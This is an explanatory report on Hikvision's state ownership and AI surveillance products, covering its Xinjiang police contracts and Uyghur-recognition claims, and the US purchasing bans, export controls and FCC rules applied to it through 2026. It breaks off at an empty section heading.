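# Hikvision: AI video surveillance, Xinjiang and US sanctions

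## The company, its owners and how its AI cameras work

Hikvision (Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology) is a Chinese company that makes security cameras, video recorders and the software that analyses their footage. It is the world's largest supplier of video-surveillance equipment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* (2026), and took in about 92.5 billion yuan in 2025. Hikvision and Dahua, its main Chinese rival, together held over a third of the world market for security cameras in 2021, according to *Surveillance Tech Series*, a study by the Uyghur Human Rights Project (UHRP), an advocacy group in Washington. Hikvision's subsidiaries include EZVIZ, which sells home cameras, and Hikrobot, which makes warehouse robots and vision systems for factories. The Chinese state controls the company, Chinese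 police forces buy its products, and the United States has restricted its trade since 2019, largely because of its part in surveilling Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

### Who owns it and who runs it

Hikvision began in November 2001 as an offshoot of the 52nd Research Institute, a Hangzhou laboratory that belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state-owned defence electronics group. A state company tied to the institute took 51%, and Gong Hongjia, a private investor, took the other 49%. Hu Yangzhong, who had been an engineer at the institute since 1989, became general manager. Hikvision's shares have traded in Shenzhen since May 2010.

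Public contracts helped Hikvision grow. *Hikvision, Corporate Governance, and the Risks of Chinese Technology*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists security work for the 2008 Beijing Olympics and a $1.2 billion deal in 2011 for a camera system in Chongqing.

The latest full list of shareholders, in Hikvision's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), gives the position on 31 December 2025. These are the holdings that matter for control:

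| Shareholder | Stake | Connection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CETHIK Group | 37.28% | CETC subsidiary, the controlling shareholder |
| Gong Hongjia | 10.50% | Co-founder |
| Hangzhou Weixun | 4.92% | Partnership that acts in concert with Hu Yangzhong |
| CETC Investment Holdings | 2.71% | CETC's investment arm |
| Hangzhou Pukang | 1.99% | Partnership that acts in concert with Gong |
| 52nd Research Institute | 1.97% | CETC |
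| Hu Yangzhong | 1.70% | Chairman |

CETC's three holdings add up to just under 42%, almost exactly the 41.88% that CSIS gave around 2020. That is less than a majority, but the next largest bloc, Gong and his partnership, has about 12.5%, and several hundred thousand shareholders divide most of the rest. Under Chinese company law, changing the articles of association requires two-thirds of the votes cast, so CETC can block a change by itself. Hikvision names CETC as its "actual controller" in its filings.

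Hikvision disputes that CETHIK's control of the company means CETHIK directs it. Its annual report describes its business, staff, assets, organisation and finances as independent of CETHIK, and says no senior manager holds a post or draws pay there. *Hikvision PRC Government Owner CETHIK* (2017) is the best-known challenge to that description. It was published by IPVM, a subscription-funded US trade publication on video surveillance whose reporting supplies much of the evidence on Hikvision. IPVM found on CETHIK's Chinese-language website that the parent counted Hikvision's revenue and its roughly 20,000 employees as its own. CETHIK reported revenue of 33.91 billion yuan for 2016, of which Hikvision accounted for 31.9 billion. This is weaker evidence against Hikvision's independence than IPVM suggests, since any parent company consolidates the accounts of a firm it controls. But it does show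 that CETHIK is little more than a state holding company for Hikvision, rather than an investor with a portfolio of businesses.

Hikvision's leadership is better evidence of its ties to the state than its accounts are. For years, Chen Zongnian held the top posts at both Hikvision and its state owners. IPVM's *Hikvision Exec Shiliang Pu Is PRC Ministry of Public Security (MPS) Leader* quotes Hikvision's 2015 annual report, which lists Chen as head of the 52nd Institute, chairman and Communist Party secretary of CETHIK, and chairman of Hikvision at the same time. The Party post matters because the Party committee in a Chinese state-owned group considers major decisions before the board makes them. In 2018 Chen also joined the National People's Congress, China's legislature.

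Chen has since left Hikvision's board. He chaired the meeting of 17 July 2024 that nominated his successors, and Hikvision's *第五届董事会第二十一次会议决议公告* (2024), the notice of its resolutions, does not list him among the nominees. Hu became chairman that August after more than 22 years as general manager, so accounts that still call Chen the chairman are out of date. Chen's departure did not end Hikvision's ties to CETHIK. The 2025 report lists him as CETHIK's legal representative, and Hu sat on CETHIK's board from 2013 to 2022, according to Hikvision's *Board of Directors* page. The new general manager, Xu Peng, started his career at the 52nd Institute, and another director, Xu Lixing, is CETHIK's chief accountant.

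CETC's shareholding lets it choose the board and set the company's strategy, but does not show whether it has ever told Hikvision what to build or asked it for footage. Many Western critics base their concern about footage on Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, under which organisations "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". The article applies equally to private and state-controlled Chinese companies.

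### From a video frame to an alert

Hikvision (2026) says the company formed its first team for intelligent algorithms in 2006. The systems that built its reputation with police forces came a decade later, when deep learning (training many-layered neural networks on large sets of examples) made it practical to detect and compare faces in ordinary street footage. Hikvision sells the technology in three tiers. DeepinView cameras have a built-in processor for neural networks. DeepinMind recorders and servers sit on the customer's premises and serve a group of cameras. AI Cloud is a design that connects both to a central data centre, which for a police force may cover a whole city.

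A neural network in the DeepinView camera scans each frame and draws boxes around the people, faces and vehicles it has been trained to find. The camera follows each box from frame to frame, so a woman who appears in forty frames while walking through a station entrance is counted as one person. It keeps the clearest picture of her face. It can then send a few small images with the time and place attached, which takes far less bandwidth than streaming continuous video for a distant computer to search.

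To match the face, a second network then turns the picture of it into a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. The network is trained to produce similar vectors for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar vectors for two different people. The system compares the woman's vector *a* with the vector *b* of each face on a watchlist, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), which approaches 1 as the two align. It reports a match when the similarity is above a threshold that the operator sets. Some DeepinView cameras hold a small face library and do the matching on board. A DeepinMind server handles larger lists for a building or a district, and the police data centre handles the largest.

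The threshold matters more than any headline accuracy figure. If 50,000 people pass the station each day and the watchlist has 1,000 faces, the system makes 50 million comparisons a day. If only one in a million wrongly clears the threshold, officers will get about 50 false alerts a day at that entrance. A higher threshold reduces false alerts but misses more people on the watchlist.

Attribute recognition software labels people by sex, approximate age, glasses, hat, clothing colour and, in some Hikvision products, ethnicity. It can do this without a watchlist and without identifying anyone. Newer cameras can produce these labels themselves, and a DeepinMind server can add them to footage from older cameras that lack the processor to do so.

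The system stores each sighting in a database as a record with a time, a location, a thumbnail, a face vector and a set of labels, and an officer can search the records from thousands of cameras at once. This is the main function of the AI Cloud tier, which can also link sightings of one face from different cameras into a route across the city, even for someone who was not on any list when the cameras recorded her.

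If a face matches or a rule is broken, an alert appears on an operator's screen, usually with the captured face beside the stored one and a similarity score. A person then decides what to do. How well this works as a check depends on how many alerts come in and what happens to an officer who ignores one.

### Guanlan and the upgrade of China's camera network

The labels in that account come from a fixed list. If nobody trained the software to recognise umbrellas, an officer cannot search for them. Guanlan, the family of large AI models that Hikvision has developed over roughly the past five years, removes much of that limit. Models of this type learn from pictures paired with text to represent a description and a matching image as nearby vectors. The search engine turns a typed phrase into a vector and returns the footage nearest to it. Guanlan models also interpret a scene as a whole, so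 the system can raise alerts about what people are doing as well as who they are. According to its annual report, Hikvision launched hundreds of products with large models in 2025, for cameras, local equipment and cloud centres. Ordinary business customers are getting AI features too. In September, Hikvision (2026) added an AI engine called HIKO to Hik-Connect 7, its cloud software for security management.

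In China these products become part of a camera network that the state has been building for two decades. Skynet, a police programme dating from the mid-2000s, put linked cameras in city streets and public places. From the mid-2010s, Sharp Eyes extended the network to villages and small towns and connected cameras belonging to businesses and residential compounds. Safe Cities are local projects, such as the 2011 Chongqing deal, that connect cameras, alarms and a police command centre in a single municipality. In 2020 ChinaFile, an online magazine of the Asia Society, analysed some 76,000 government procurement notices from 2004 onwards and judged the coordination between these systems "partial at best" and their effectiveness uncertain.

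The most detailed account of the current upgrade is a Financial Times investigation, *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026), which drew on more than a dozen procurement documents and on interviews with people who knew the contracts. In one document, the town of Yaodu in Sichuan province sets aside 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 high-definition cameras with software that detects abnormal behaviour and triggers alerts, or a little over 5,000 yuan a camera. A tender from the Datong police lists many Hikvision products, including cameras that identify a person's gender, posture and clothing. Hikvision's distributors bid for these contracts instead of the company itself, so a search for its name among winning bidders would miss them.

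A Hikvision executive told Olcott that police can now find a clip by typing a prompt instead of going through footage by hand. Earlier products could retrieve footage automatically only if the officer already had a picture to match. The behaviour alerts cover erratic driving, unauthorised entry, crowds starting to form, and signs of a possible suicide, such as lingering near a bridge. According to industry insiders, the first installations are in dense urban areas, including around military sites and government buildings.

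In 2024, after a series of violent attacks in public places, the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, told police forces to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing. Minxin Pei, who studies Chinese governance at Claremont McKenna College, told Olcott that the older system was reactive and poor at reading the intentions of people the police were not already watching.

Spending has been modest so far. The 12 tenders with budgets that Olcott reviewed ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. Analysts estimate that the first generation of cameras, from the mid-2010s, cost 300 billion yuan. China has roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts, so if each spent the top figure once, the total would be about 28 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the original outlay. The new cameras can cost up to three times as much as the old ones, and some local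 governments are already late in paying for existing contracts. Some governments keep their cameras and replace only the intermediate servers with "AI PCs" that analyse the video locally.

Tenders are good evidence of what police forces want and what they will pay, but weak evidence of whether the equipment works. The investigation's only report of results comes from industry executives, who said that police in Hangzhou, Hikvision's home city, were saving a lot of time. That is believable for text search, but it doesn't show how often behaviour alerts are right.

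Critics of behaviour analytics start from that gap. Most people who linger on a bridge are looking at the river, and even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms when the event it looks for is very rare. That may be acceptable for suicide prevention, since a false alarm leads only to a short conversation. Crowd alerts are harder to defend in this way, because the function that warns of a crush outside a stadium also warns of a protest, and the software works without distinguishing between them. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Olcott that the philosophy behind China's surveillance was becoming "more comprehensive". Hikvision answered that its products "record the objective, real world" and digitise routine work that people used to do by hand. That description fits software that marks a passer-by as abnormal less well than it fits a camera, because someone had to decide what counts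 as normal.

The evidence for emotion recognition is weaker still. Zhang (2026), in *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*, reported from a police-equipment exhibition in Beijing on cameras that, according to the firms selling them, measure a suspect's vital signs and even core motivation. The exhibitors included Tiandy, a smaller competitor of Hikvision. The Hikvision items in Olcott's tenders cover only visible features, posture and clothing. The scientific objection is that facial expressions are not a reliable guide to feelings. People scowl when they concentrate and smile when they are nervous, and a suspect in a police station has reasons to look afraid whether or not he has done anything. A system that infers guilt from such signs gives the officer a number that has no sound basis but is difficult for the suspect to dispute.

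### Xinjiang

The most serious accusations against Hikvision concern Xinjiang, a region in China's far north-west. It is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of more than 11 million. From 2017 the authorities there detained large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other Muslim minorities, most of them without trial, in a network of camps. Outside estimates commonly put the number detained at a million or more. In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that serious human rights violations had taken place and that the detentions may constitute crimes against humanity. Beijing rejects the finding and describes the camps as vocational training centres set up to counter terrorism and extremism. In December 2019 it announced that all the trainees had graduated.

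## Evidence on Xinjiang and the recognition of Uyghurs

Hikvision does not dispute that it worked for the police in Xinjiang. In 2017, the year the mass detentions began, one of its subsidiaries won five surveillance projects there worth about 1.86 billion yuan ($275 million) in all, and the company listed them in its financial reports for several years. It denies knowing how the police would use the systems or having any control over them. It also denies that its products can pick out Uyghurs.

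### The five police projects

All five were build-and-operate contracts, under which the company finances and builds a system, runs it for years and then hands it to the government without further payment. Healy, in *Hikvision, Xinjiang, Uyghurs & Human Rights Abuses*, a white paper that IPVM published in May 2022, sets out what each one covered:

| Place | Value | Main contents | Hikvision to operate until |
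| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pishan | $53m | Face recognition across the county, mosque cameras, a detention camp | 2040 |
| Moyu | $46m | About 35,000 cameras, 967 mosques, a detention camp | 2035 |
| Yutian | $58m | Safe City policing system, mosque cameras | 2034 |
| Urumqi | $73m | About 30,000 cameras, police checkpoints, drones | 2028 |
| Lop | $55m | Surveillance network with an analysis centre | Not given |

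Elsewhere in the paper, Healy counts Yutian among the contracts that covered a camp. Norway's Council on Ethics, which advises the country's sovereign wealth fund, named only Pishan and Moyu in *Recommendation to exclude Hangzhou Hikvision Digital Technology Co Ltd from investment* (2020). The Council worked partly from procurement documents that are no longer public, so the Yutian claim is less secure.

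Moyu, a rural county in southern Xinjiang with more than half a million people, is the best-documented case. UHRP reports 4,835 cameras for the county's 967 mosques, or five per mosque. A video link was to carry sermons into the mosques from a studio run by the county's Ethnic Affairs Commission. IPVM found that the tender also included six panoramic cameras for a re-education camp. The Intercept, in *Leaked Tape Reveals How Spy Camera Firm Used Ex-U.S. Official*, quoted from its copy of the contract, which describes the county as about 97% Uyghur, with a "strong religious atmosphere". The news agency AFP also obtained the tender documents, according to the South African news site Daily Maverick.

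A tender shows only what the buyer ordered. However, Hikvision states in *关于终止五个 PPP 项目合同的公告* (2024), a stock-exchange notice on the end of the contracts, that it completed all five projects in 2018 and that a maintenance period of 10 to 20 years then began. The notice has no inventory, so it doesn't prove that every camera in the Moyu plan was installed. A contract also can't show that a particular camera led to a particular arrest.

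The contracts are hard to reconcile with Hikvision's usual defence that it makes devices and cannot tell what buyers do with them. A representative told Reuters in 2019 that the company did not know where or how people used its products. In 2021 Fraser Sampson, then the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked Hikvision's British office about Xinjiang. The office replied that operational matters were "not within our remit". Sampson answered that the projects were "very clearly a joint enterprise arrangement" and that operations were therefore part of the company's job.

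In Hikvision's partial defence, operating such a system may mean keeping the servers running and replacing broken cameras while police officers watch the screens, and the company calls its work after construction "maintenance". But the 2024 notice also describes five local project companies, which Hikvision set up with local-government investment firms to build, maintain and manage the systems. Hikvision had a subsidiary in Moyu and a contract for Moyu's mosques, so it knew where its cameras were and who the customer was.

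Hikvision's work in Xinjiang went beyond the five projects. Healy found a tender from the Aksu area in which officials justified buying Hikvision equipment without open bidding on the grounds that "most of" Xinjiang's county and city command centres for "stability maintenance" already used its platform. Because the officials had an incentive to stress how common the platform was, their claim is at best a rough guide to Hikvision's market share. IPVM also found advertisements, dated 2017 to 2019, for Hikvision jobs at a paramilitary police base in Urumqi. The jobs were open only to Han Chinese, and one involved labelling images and video, a routine step in training recognition software. Hikvision replied that it had no research institute in Xinjiang, had not approved the advertisements and wanted the staff for commercial customers.

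The five contracts ended in late 2024. According to the notice of 14 December, the parties terminated them by agreement, and the project companies will settle their debts and do no other business. Hikvision gave no reason and did not mention human rights. Biometric Update's *Hikvision cancels 5 biometric surveillance contracts in Xinjiang* suggests that the company wanted to head off new sanctions under the incoming Trump administration. That is plausible but unconfirmed, and the United States had already blacklisted the five project companies in March 2023. Hikvision has also told Norway's Council on Ethics that it has left the projects. The notice does not identify who runs the cameras now. The police most likely kept them, since the contracts provided for the systems to go to the government eventually.

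### Cameras in the camps, and the police data system

Footage from several detention sites shows Hikvision cameras on the walls. The BBC filmed one at a camp in 2019. In 2021 a travel blogger filmed more while visiting sites that BuzzFeed News had located from satellite images, and Healy identified the models. At a camp in Mori county he identified four DarkFighterX cameras, two of them on guard towers, and a 360-degree PanoVu. At the Jimsar detention centre he had only a casing typical of the brand to go on. The footage establishes that the equipment was there, but not who sold or installed it. Hikvision sells largely through distributors, so a camera can reach a camp without the company signing anything.

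Ovalbek Turdakun, a Kyrgyz Christian now in the United States, spent ten months in detention and recalled that Hikvision cameras acted as "virtual guards", according to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips*. The cameras covered the cell he shared with 22 others around the clock. Guards used attached speakers to order the men to stay seated and silent, and the men had to ask the camera for permission to use the toilet. He is one witness, but his account fits a book cited by Healy, in which cameras allowed one to three guards to manage a whole floor. Together with the Pishan and Moyu contracts, this is strong evidence that Hikvision's cameras were in the camps and that the company had agreed to put them there in at least those two counties.

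The Xinjiang Police Files, internal documents from 2017 and 2018 that someone leaked to the researcher Adrian Zenz and that 14 media organisations received in May 2022, show the same equipment in use on the roads. UHRP describes a police report from Shufu county, near Kashgar, in which an alarm about a vehicle includes a "Hikvision device ID" for the camera that read its number plate. In another Kashgar report, border officers flagged down a car after an alert from a "Hikvision device", supposedly on suspicion of terrorism. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times dismissed the leak as "lies of the century". Hikvision did not respond to questions about the leak, but had earlier called reports of its cameras' role in the crackdown "unsubstantiated", according to Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022).

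UHRP links these alarms to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police data system built by CETC, Hikvision's state-owned parent. IJOP combines records from cameras, checkpoints and other sources and flags people for investigation or detention. There is good evidence that Hikvision's cameras fed data into the system, but it is much less clear whether Hikvision helped to build it. UHRP cites Human Rights Watch and Foreign Policy for a 2017 contract to supply equipment, including "Wi-Fi sniffers" that collect the identifying codes of nearby phones and laptops. Healy adds a 2018 job advertisement in which an Urumqi company claimed to be working with CETC and Hikvision on "the overall project". The advertisement mentions IJOP in a separate passage and doesn't specify what Hikvision did.

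Healy (2021) had himself written in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, an expert report for the unofficial Uyghur Tribunal, that Hikvision was "not known to have worked directly with CETC to design IJOP". The advertisement does little to change that, because selling equipment for a platform is different from designing it. A shared owner is not evidence of joint work, though it is a reason to look for it.

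### The Prosper review

Hikvision mainly responds to questions about Xinjiang by citing a review of its five projects there. It commissioned the review in 2019 from Pierre-Richard Prosper, a Washington lawyer and former US ambassador-at-large for war crimes issues. The company has published only one sentence of the report, in which Prosper's team said it did not find that Hikvision entered the projects "with the intent to knowingly engage in human rights abuses", committed abuses knowingly or intentionally, or acted "in willful disregard".

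In March 2023 Prosper described the review to Hikvision's Australian partners at a conference near Sydney. IPVM obtained a recording and shared it with The Intercept and Axios, which reported on it in *Hikvision internal review found contracts targeted Uyghurs*. Prosper said Hikvision had bid for around 15 projects in Xinjiang and won five, and that his team had received about 15,000 pages of documents and read about 5,000 of them line by line. He called Moyu "the most concerning on paper" because the contract identified Uyghurs as a group and called for surveillance of religious sites. He had told the company "This is a problem" and "We're not going to absolve the company", but also "We don't think you were responsible", adding that it had missed some warning signs.

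The recording does not contradict the published sentence, which is about intent, because a company can sign a contract that should have worried it without meaning any harm. But the sentence omits the warning signs the lawyers had found in the contracts, and without the report, outsiders cannot judge how the lawyers ruled out wilful disregard. Prosper also said that Hikvision built the systems and handed them over without knowing how the government meant to use them. He cited no documents for this claim, and it fits poorly with contracts that kept the company involved for years afterwards.

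He attributed the missed signs to a "blind spot", saying Chinese companies had heard about terrorism in Xinjiang but not about foreign complaints of abuse. That is most believable for 2017, before most of the foreign reporting on the camps. It cannot explain the later years, because Hikvision's 2019 social-responsibility report acknowledged "numerous reports" of video surveillance playing a part in human rights violations, its own lawyers had warned it by 2020, and the contracts ran until 2024. In its reply to Axios, Hikvision described the Sydney talk as training and referred to Prosper's published conclusion.

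### How far to trust IPVM

Organisations other than IPVM have checked much of the evidence on the contracts. AFP, The Intercept and the Council on Ethics each obtained Moyu documents, and Hikvision's own filings confirm all five projects. The evidence on ethnicity recognition depends far more on IPVM, which found most of the product documents and was often the last to see them on Hikvision's websites.

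IPVM takes no advertising or sponsorship, and its founder owns all of it. Some of its more than 15,000 paying subscribers work for government bodies. Hikvision has accused IPVM of bias for years, and in 2017 the head of Hikvision's North American business complained of "National Enquirer-style lies". In 2021 Hikvision left the Security Industry Association, a US trade body, because it would no longer share membership with IPVM, which it accused of bullying and "opaque financial motives". Hikvision also complained to Congress that IPVM was lobbying without declaring it. IPVM says it reviewed its contacts with officials and found that it did not have to register.

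IPVM is hostile to Hikvision. In its 2022 white paper, published while Washington was considering heavier sanctions, it presented "the case against Hikvision" and argued that such sanctions would fit existing US policy. It has also made mistakes: its 2019 article on Uyghur recognition originally carried a picture of a man from another Muslim minority, the Hui, and Healy's 2021 report attributed a Shenzhen police standard to Xinjiang. However, IPVM prints the original Chinese and links to archived copies of many of the pages it cites, so readers can check them. In the replies that IPVM and others have quoted, Hikvision has called some details wrong or out of date, but has not called the documents forgeries.

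### Labelling people as Uyghur

The earliest report of Hikvision software classifying people by ethnicity came in May 2018, when IPVM reported on a demonstration at an industry conference in China. The software marked people on screen as "ethnic minority" or not, without naming a group. In April 2019 the New York Times quoted an unnamed source who said Hikvision had begun phasing the function out in 2018.

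That same month, Google indexed a page on Hikvision's Chinese website for a camera that could determine a person's sex, skin colour and ethnicity, "such as Uyghurs, Han", with an accuracy of at least 90%. Hikvision deleted the page in November 2019, after IPVM asked about it. The company told the BBC that the details were "incorrect" and that someone had uploaded them without proper review. It told the Danish newspaper Politiken, in a statement quoted in IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled*, that a recognition function had existed but "was not focused on any single ethnic group", and that a firmware update had removed it. The second statement is the firmest evidence because in it Hikvision itself confirms that it sold a minority label, though not that the label singled out Uyghurs.

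Accuracy of 90% would be poor for finding a rare group. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time about both Uyghurs and everyone else, and 10,000 people pass a camera in an eastern city, 10 of them Uyghur. It would correctly flag 9 of the 10 Uyghurs, but it would also flag 999 of the other 9,990 people, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. At 70% accuracy, the minimum required by a draft police guideline from 2017, 7 flags would be correct and 2,997 would be wrong.

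In Moyu, where 97% of residents are Uyghur, 90% accuracy would give 8,730 correct flags and only 30 wrong ones for every 10,000 people. The police would learn almost nothing, because they could assume that a passer-by was Uyghur without using a camera. The label is useful mainly where Uyghurs are few, which is also where it is most often wrong. Police demand fit this pattern, as the 12 government projects requiring Uyghur recognition that IPVM listed in 2019 were all outside Xinjiang. The tenders are evidence of a market but not of Hikvision's share in it, because they do not identify the suppliers, and Huawei, Megvii, Dahua and others had developed similar software.

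Hikvision helped write some of the technical standards behind such tenders. Healy lists it as a co-author of three: a 2017 national police standard for video databases, a 2017 Henan standard for residential districts and a 2020 Shenzhen standard for industrial parks. All three have data fields for ethnicity and skin colour. Biometric Update's *China's controversial face biometrics standards co-authored by Dahua, Hikvision, Yitu* reports that Dahua, also listed as a co-author of the national standard, denied taking part.

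Healy concludes that Hikvision helped to shape a policy of targeting Uyghurs. The standards alone don't establish this, because their fields cover ethnicity in general and police can fill them in from Chinese identity cards, which record ethnicity. His stronger evidence is that police tenders often cite the national standards and then ask for Uyghur recognition by name. An engineer who helped to draft those fields would have had a good idea of how buyers wanted to use them.

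Some evidence suggests that the function remained available after Hikvision announced its removal. In 2020 the company posted a web page for a DeepinMind server with a minority label that could be set to "unknown", "yes" or "no". In July 2022 Hikvision again said it had stopped supplying such software. Five months later Chengmai county, on the southern island of Hainan, signed a $6 million surveillance contract that specified Hikvision products. IPVM obtained the 85-page document, which lists Uyghur detection as part of the "Standard Configuration". The order included 210 cameras and Hikvision software that sorts people into unknown, non-minority or Uyghur, according to Candid.Technology.

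The China Project acknowledged in a correction that Hikvision was not the contractor, so UHRP is wrong to call it the signatory. The buyer may also have copied an old specification. Even so, a signed order for a named Hikvision product four years after the phase-out reportedly began needs an explanation. IPVM asked for one and got no reply.

In October 2023 IPVM found a developer guide for iSecure Center, the platform on which Hikvision's business partners build their own systems. The guide included a field called "isEthnic" to indicate whether a person belongs to an ethnic minority. Hikvision deleted the guide after an inquiry and did not comment, according to Rollet and Kashga (2023), in *China*. The field's presence in the guide does not prove that any customer used it, and software documentation often describes features that no longer work.

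Three weeks later IPVM asked about a project at Minjiang University in Fujian province, which it said included "fasting month" alerts for "ethnic minority students", an apparent reference to Muslims observing Ramadan. This time Hikvision responded by the next day. It confirmed in *IMPORTANT* (2023), a letter to its business partners, that a subsidiary was the project's general contractor. It said that the subsidiary and the university had considered the conflict with human rights principles during the tender and left the features out, so nobody had developed or deployed them. If that is accurate, the company's checks worked on this occasion, though the letter does not identify who had wanted the alerts. The letter also assures partners that no Hikvision product includes ethnic recognition, although the guide with the "isEthnic" field had been on the company's website until the month before.

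## US sanctions and bans, 2018 to 2026

Americans can still legally buy a Hikvision camera for a shop or a home. Since 2018 Congress and several federal agencies have each restricted a different kind of dealing with the company, mostly on national security grounds. The export controls are based on human rights abuses in Xinjiang, and the ban on trading its shares is based on both concerns.

| Measure | In force from | What it forbids | Stated ground | What it leaves legal |
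| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 889, first stage | August 2019 | Federal agencies buying the equipment | National security | Private, state and local purchases |
| Section 889, second stage | August 2020 | Agencies contracting with firms that use it | National security | Use by firms without federal contracts |
| Entity List | October 2019 | Exporting US goods, software or technology to Hikvision without a licence | Human rights | Buying from Hikvision |
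| Share-trading ban | January 2021, revised that August | Americans buying Hikvision's shares | Military ties, later also surveillance | Trade in its products |
| FCC authorisation halt | November 2022 | Bringing new models to market | National security | Sale of older models |
| Pentagon contracting ban | June 2026 | Defense Department contracts with Hikvision | Military ties | Private dealings |
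| FCC order on older models | July 2026 | Importing or marketing them for listed uses | National security | Other uses, and cameras already bought |

### Federal purchasing and relabelled cameras

President Trump signed the defence act containing Section 889 on 13 August 2018. The section's first stage barred federal agencies from buying systems in which Hikvision equipment is a substantial or essential part. Under the second, a company that uses such equipment can lose its federal contracts, even if the cameras have nothing to do with its government work. The second stage also barred recipients of federal grants and loans from spending that money on the equipment. Neither stage requires anyone to remove existing cameras, and a town can still buy Hikvision equipment with its own funds.

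Section 889 covers all telecommunications equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. For Hikvision, Dahua and the radio maker Hytera, it covers equipment only when the purpose is public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure, or some other national security purpose. A contractor could argue that a camera over its own car park serves none of these purposes, but it would risk losing its federal business if the argument failed. Section 889 gives no reasons for naming Hikvision, which matters because the FCC's later rules depend on the one clause that names it.

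Dozens of companies have sold Hikvision cameras under their own brands. Section 889 applies by manufacturer, so it covers these cameras too, but the buyer has to find out who made them. In July 2019, five weeks before the first deadline, Forescout, a network-security company working for some federal agencies, told Bloomberg that at least 1,700 Hikvision and Dahua cameras were still running where the law would ban them. The true figure was probably higher. Some sites had acted early, including Fort Leonard Wood, an army base in Missouri, which removed its Hikvision cameras in January 2018.

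Purchases continued after the ban. TechCrunch and IPVM reported in December 2021 that at least three federal agencies, including military ones, had bought cameras from Lorex, a brand that Dahua owned. The cameras were not Hikvision products, but the purchases show how easily a buyer can overlook a banned manufacturer when the brand name is unfamiliar. Earlier that year, the two outlets had found that at least 100 US counties, towns and cities had bought Hikvision or Dahua equipment, which was legal unless they used federal money.

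### Export controls, shares and the sanctions that did not come

The Commerce Department added Hikvision to the Entity List on 9 October 2019, together with seven other Chinese companies and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang. The department said all 28 were implicated in human rights abuses in a campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. Exporters now need a licence to send Hikvision anything subject to US export rules, including foreign-made goods with enough American content. The department presumes it will refuse licence applications, but it reviews them case by case for a narrow group of items, mainly protective gear and equipment for detecting explosives and chemical or biological agents. The rule does not restrict Hikvision's sales to Americans.

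In March 2023 the Commerce Department added the five subsidiaries behind Hikvision's police projects in Xinjiang to the Entity List. In the same rule, it added the protection of human rights to the export regulations as a ground for listing. Listing the subsidiaries probably changed little in practice, since the parent was already on the list, but Hikvision could no longer avoid the restrictions by ordering through them.

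In June 2020 the Pentagon put Hikvision on a list of companies that it linked to China's military. That November President Trump banned Americans from buying shares in the listed companies, starting on 11 January 2021. President Biden replaced his order in June 2021 with one that named 59 companies, including Hikvision, and put the Treasury in charge of the list. The new order also allowed companies to be listed for surveillance technology that enables repression or serious human rights abuse. Americans who already held shares had until June 2022 to sell them.

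The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies under Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act. Hikvision was on the first list, in June 2021, and on the January 2025 edition. The list had few direct consequences until 30 June 2026, when a ban on Defense Department contracts with listed companies took effect. From June 2027 the department also may not buy their products through intermediaries. These bans change little for Hikvision, because Section 889 had already barred it from most federal business.

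The Treasury can impose blocking sanctions, a much harsher measure that would freeze Hikvision's assets in the United States and bar Americans from almost any business with it. Foreign banks and distributors would probably back away too, for fear of being sanctioned themselves. In May 2022 the Financial Times reported that the administration was preparing to impose these sanctions over human rights, but none followed. In 2026 American dealers were openly telling the FCC about their Hikvision stock and revenue, and blocking sanctions would have made that trade illegal.

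### How a limited FCC rule stopped every new model

The FCC regulates radio emissions, and almost any electronic device gives off some, intentionally or not, so a manufacturer needs the agency's approval before selling it. In March 2021 the FCC put Hikvision on its first Covered List, copying the clause in Section 889, including its limit on purposes. The listing immediately affected phone and internet companies, because carriers that receive federal subsidies may not use listed equipment (Congressional Research Service, 2023). In November 2021 Congress passed the Secure Equipment Act, which ordered the FCC to stop authorising listed equipment altogether.

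The FCC adopted rules implementing the Secure Equipment Act in November 2022. The Security Industry Association, which Hikvision had left the year before, applauded the decision in *FCC Adopts New Rules Implementing the Secure Equipment Act of 2021* (2022). Hikvision said that the rule would do nothing for national security and would raise costs for small businesses and school districts.

The FCC formally barred Hikvision equipment only for the purposes listed in Section 889. But it also froze all of the company's applications until Hikvision documented how it would keep its products out of those uses, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The FCC had not approved any such plan by June 2026, so the freeze had kept every new Hikvision model out of the United States for more than three years.

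Hikvision and Dahua sued, arguing that their cameras did not belong on the list because they were neither "communications equipment" nor essential to broadband, as Communications Litigation Today's *Hikvision, Dahua, Government Make Final 'Covered List' Arguments at D.C. Circuit* (2023) reported. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument in April 2024 without having to decide whether the cameras were dangerous. According to Justia's *Hikvision USA, Inc. v. FCC* (2024), the court reasoned that Congress had ratified the list as it stood by passing the Secure Equipment Act, so the companies could no longer contest their place on it.

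The companies did win on the definition of "critical infrastructure". The FCC had defined it to include anything "connected to" 16 broad sectors of the economy, such as food and agriculture. The court found it implausible that everything connected to those sectors was critical to national security, struck down the definition and told the agency to write another.

That victory worked against Hikvision because the FCC would not review any compliance plan until it had adopted a new definition, which took more than two years. Hikvision filed its plan on 29 April 2024. It later asked the court to make the agency process its applications, according to Communications Daily's *Hikvision Asks D.C. Circuit to Order FCC Action on Device Certification Requests* (2025), but the freeze stayed in place.

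### Older models and the order of June 2026

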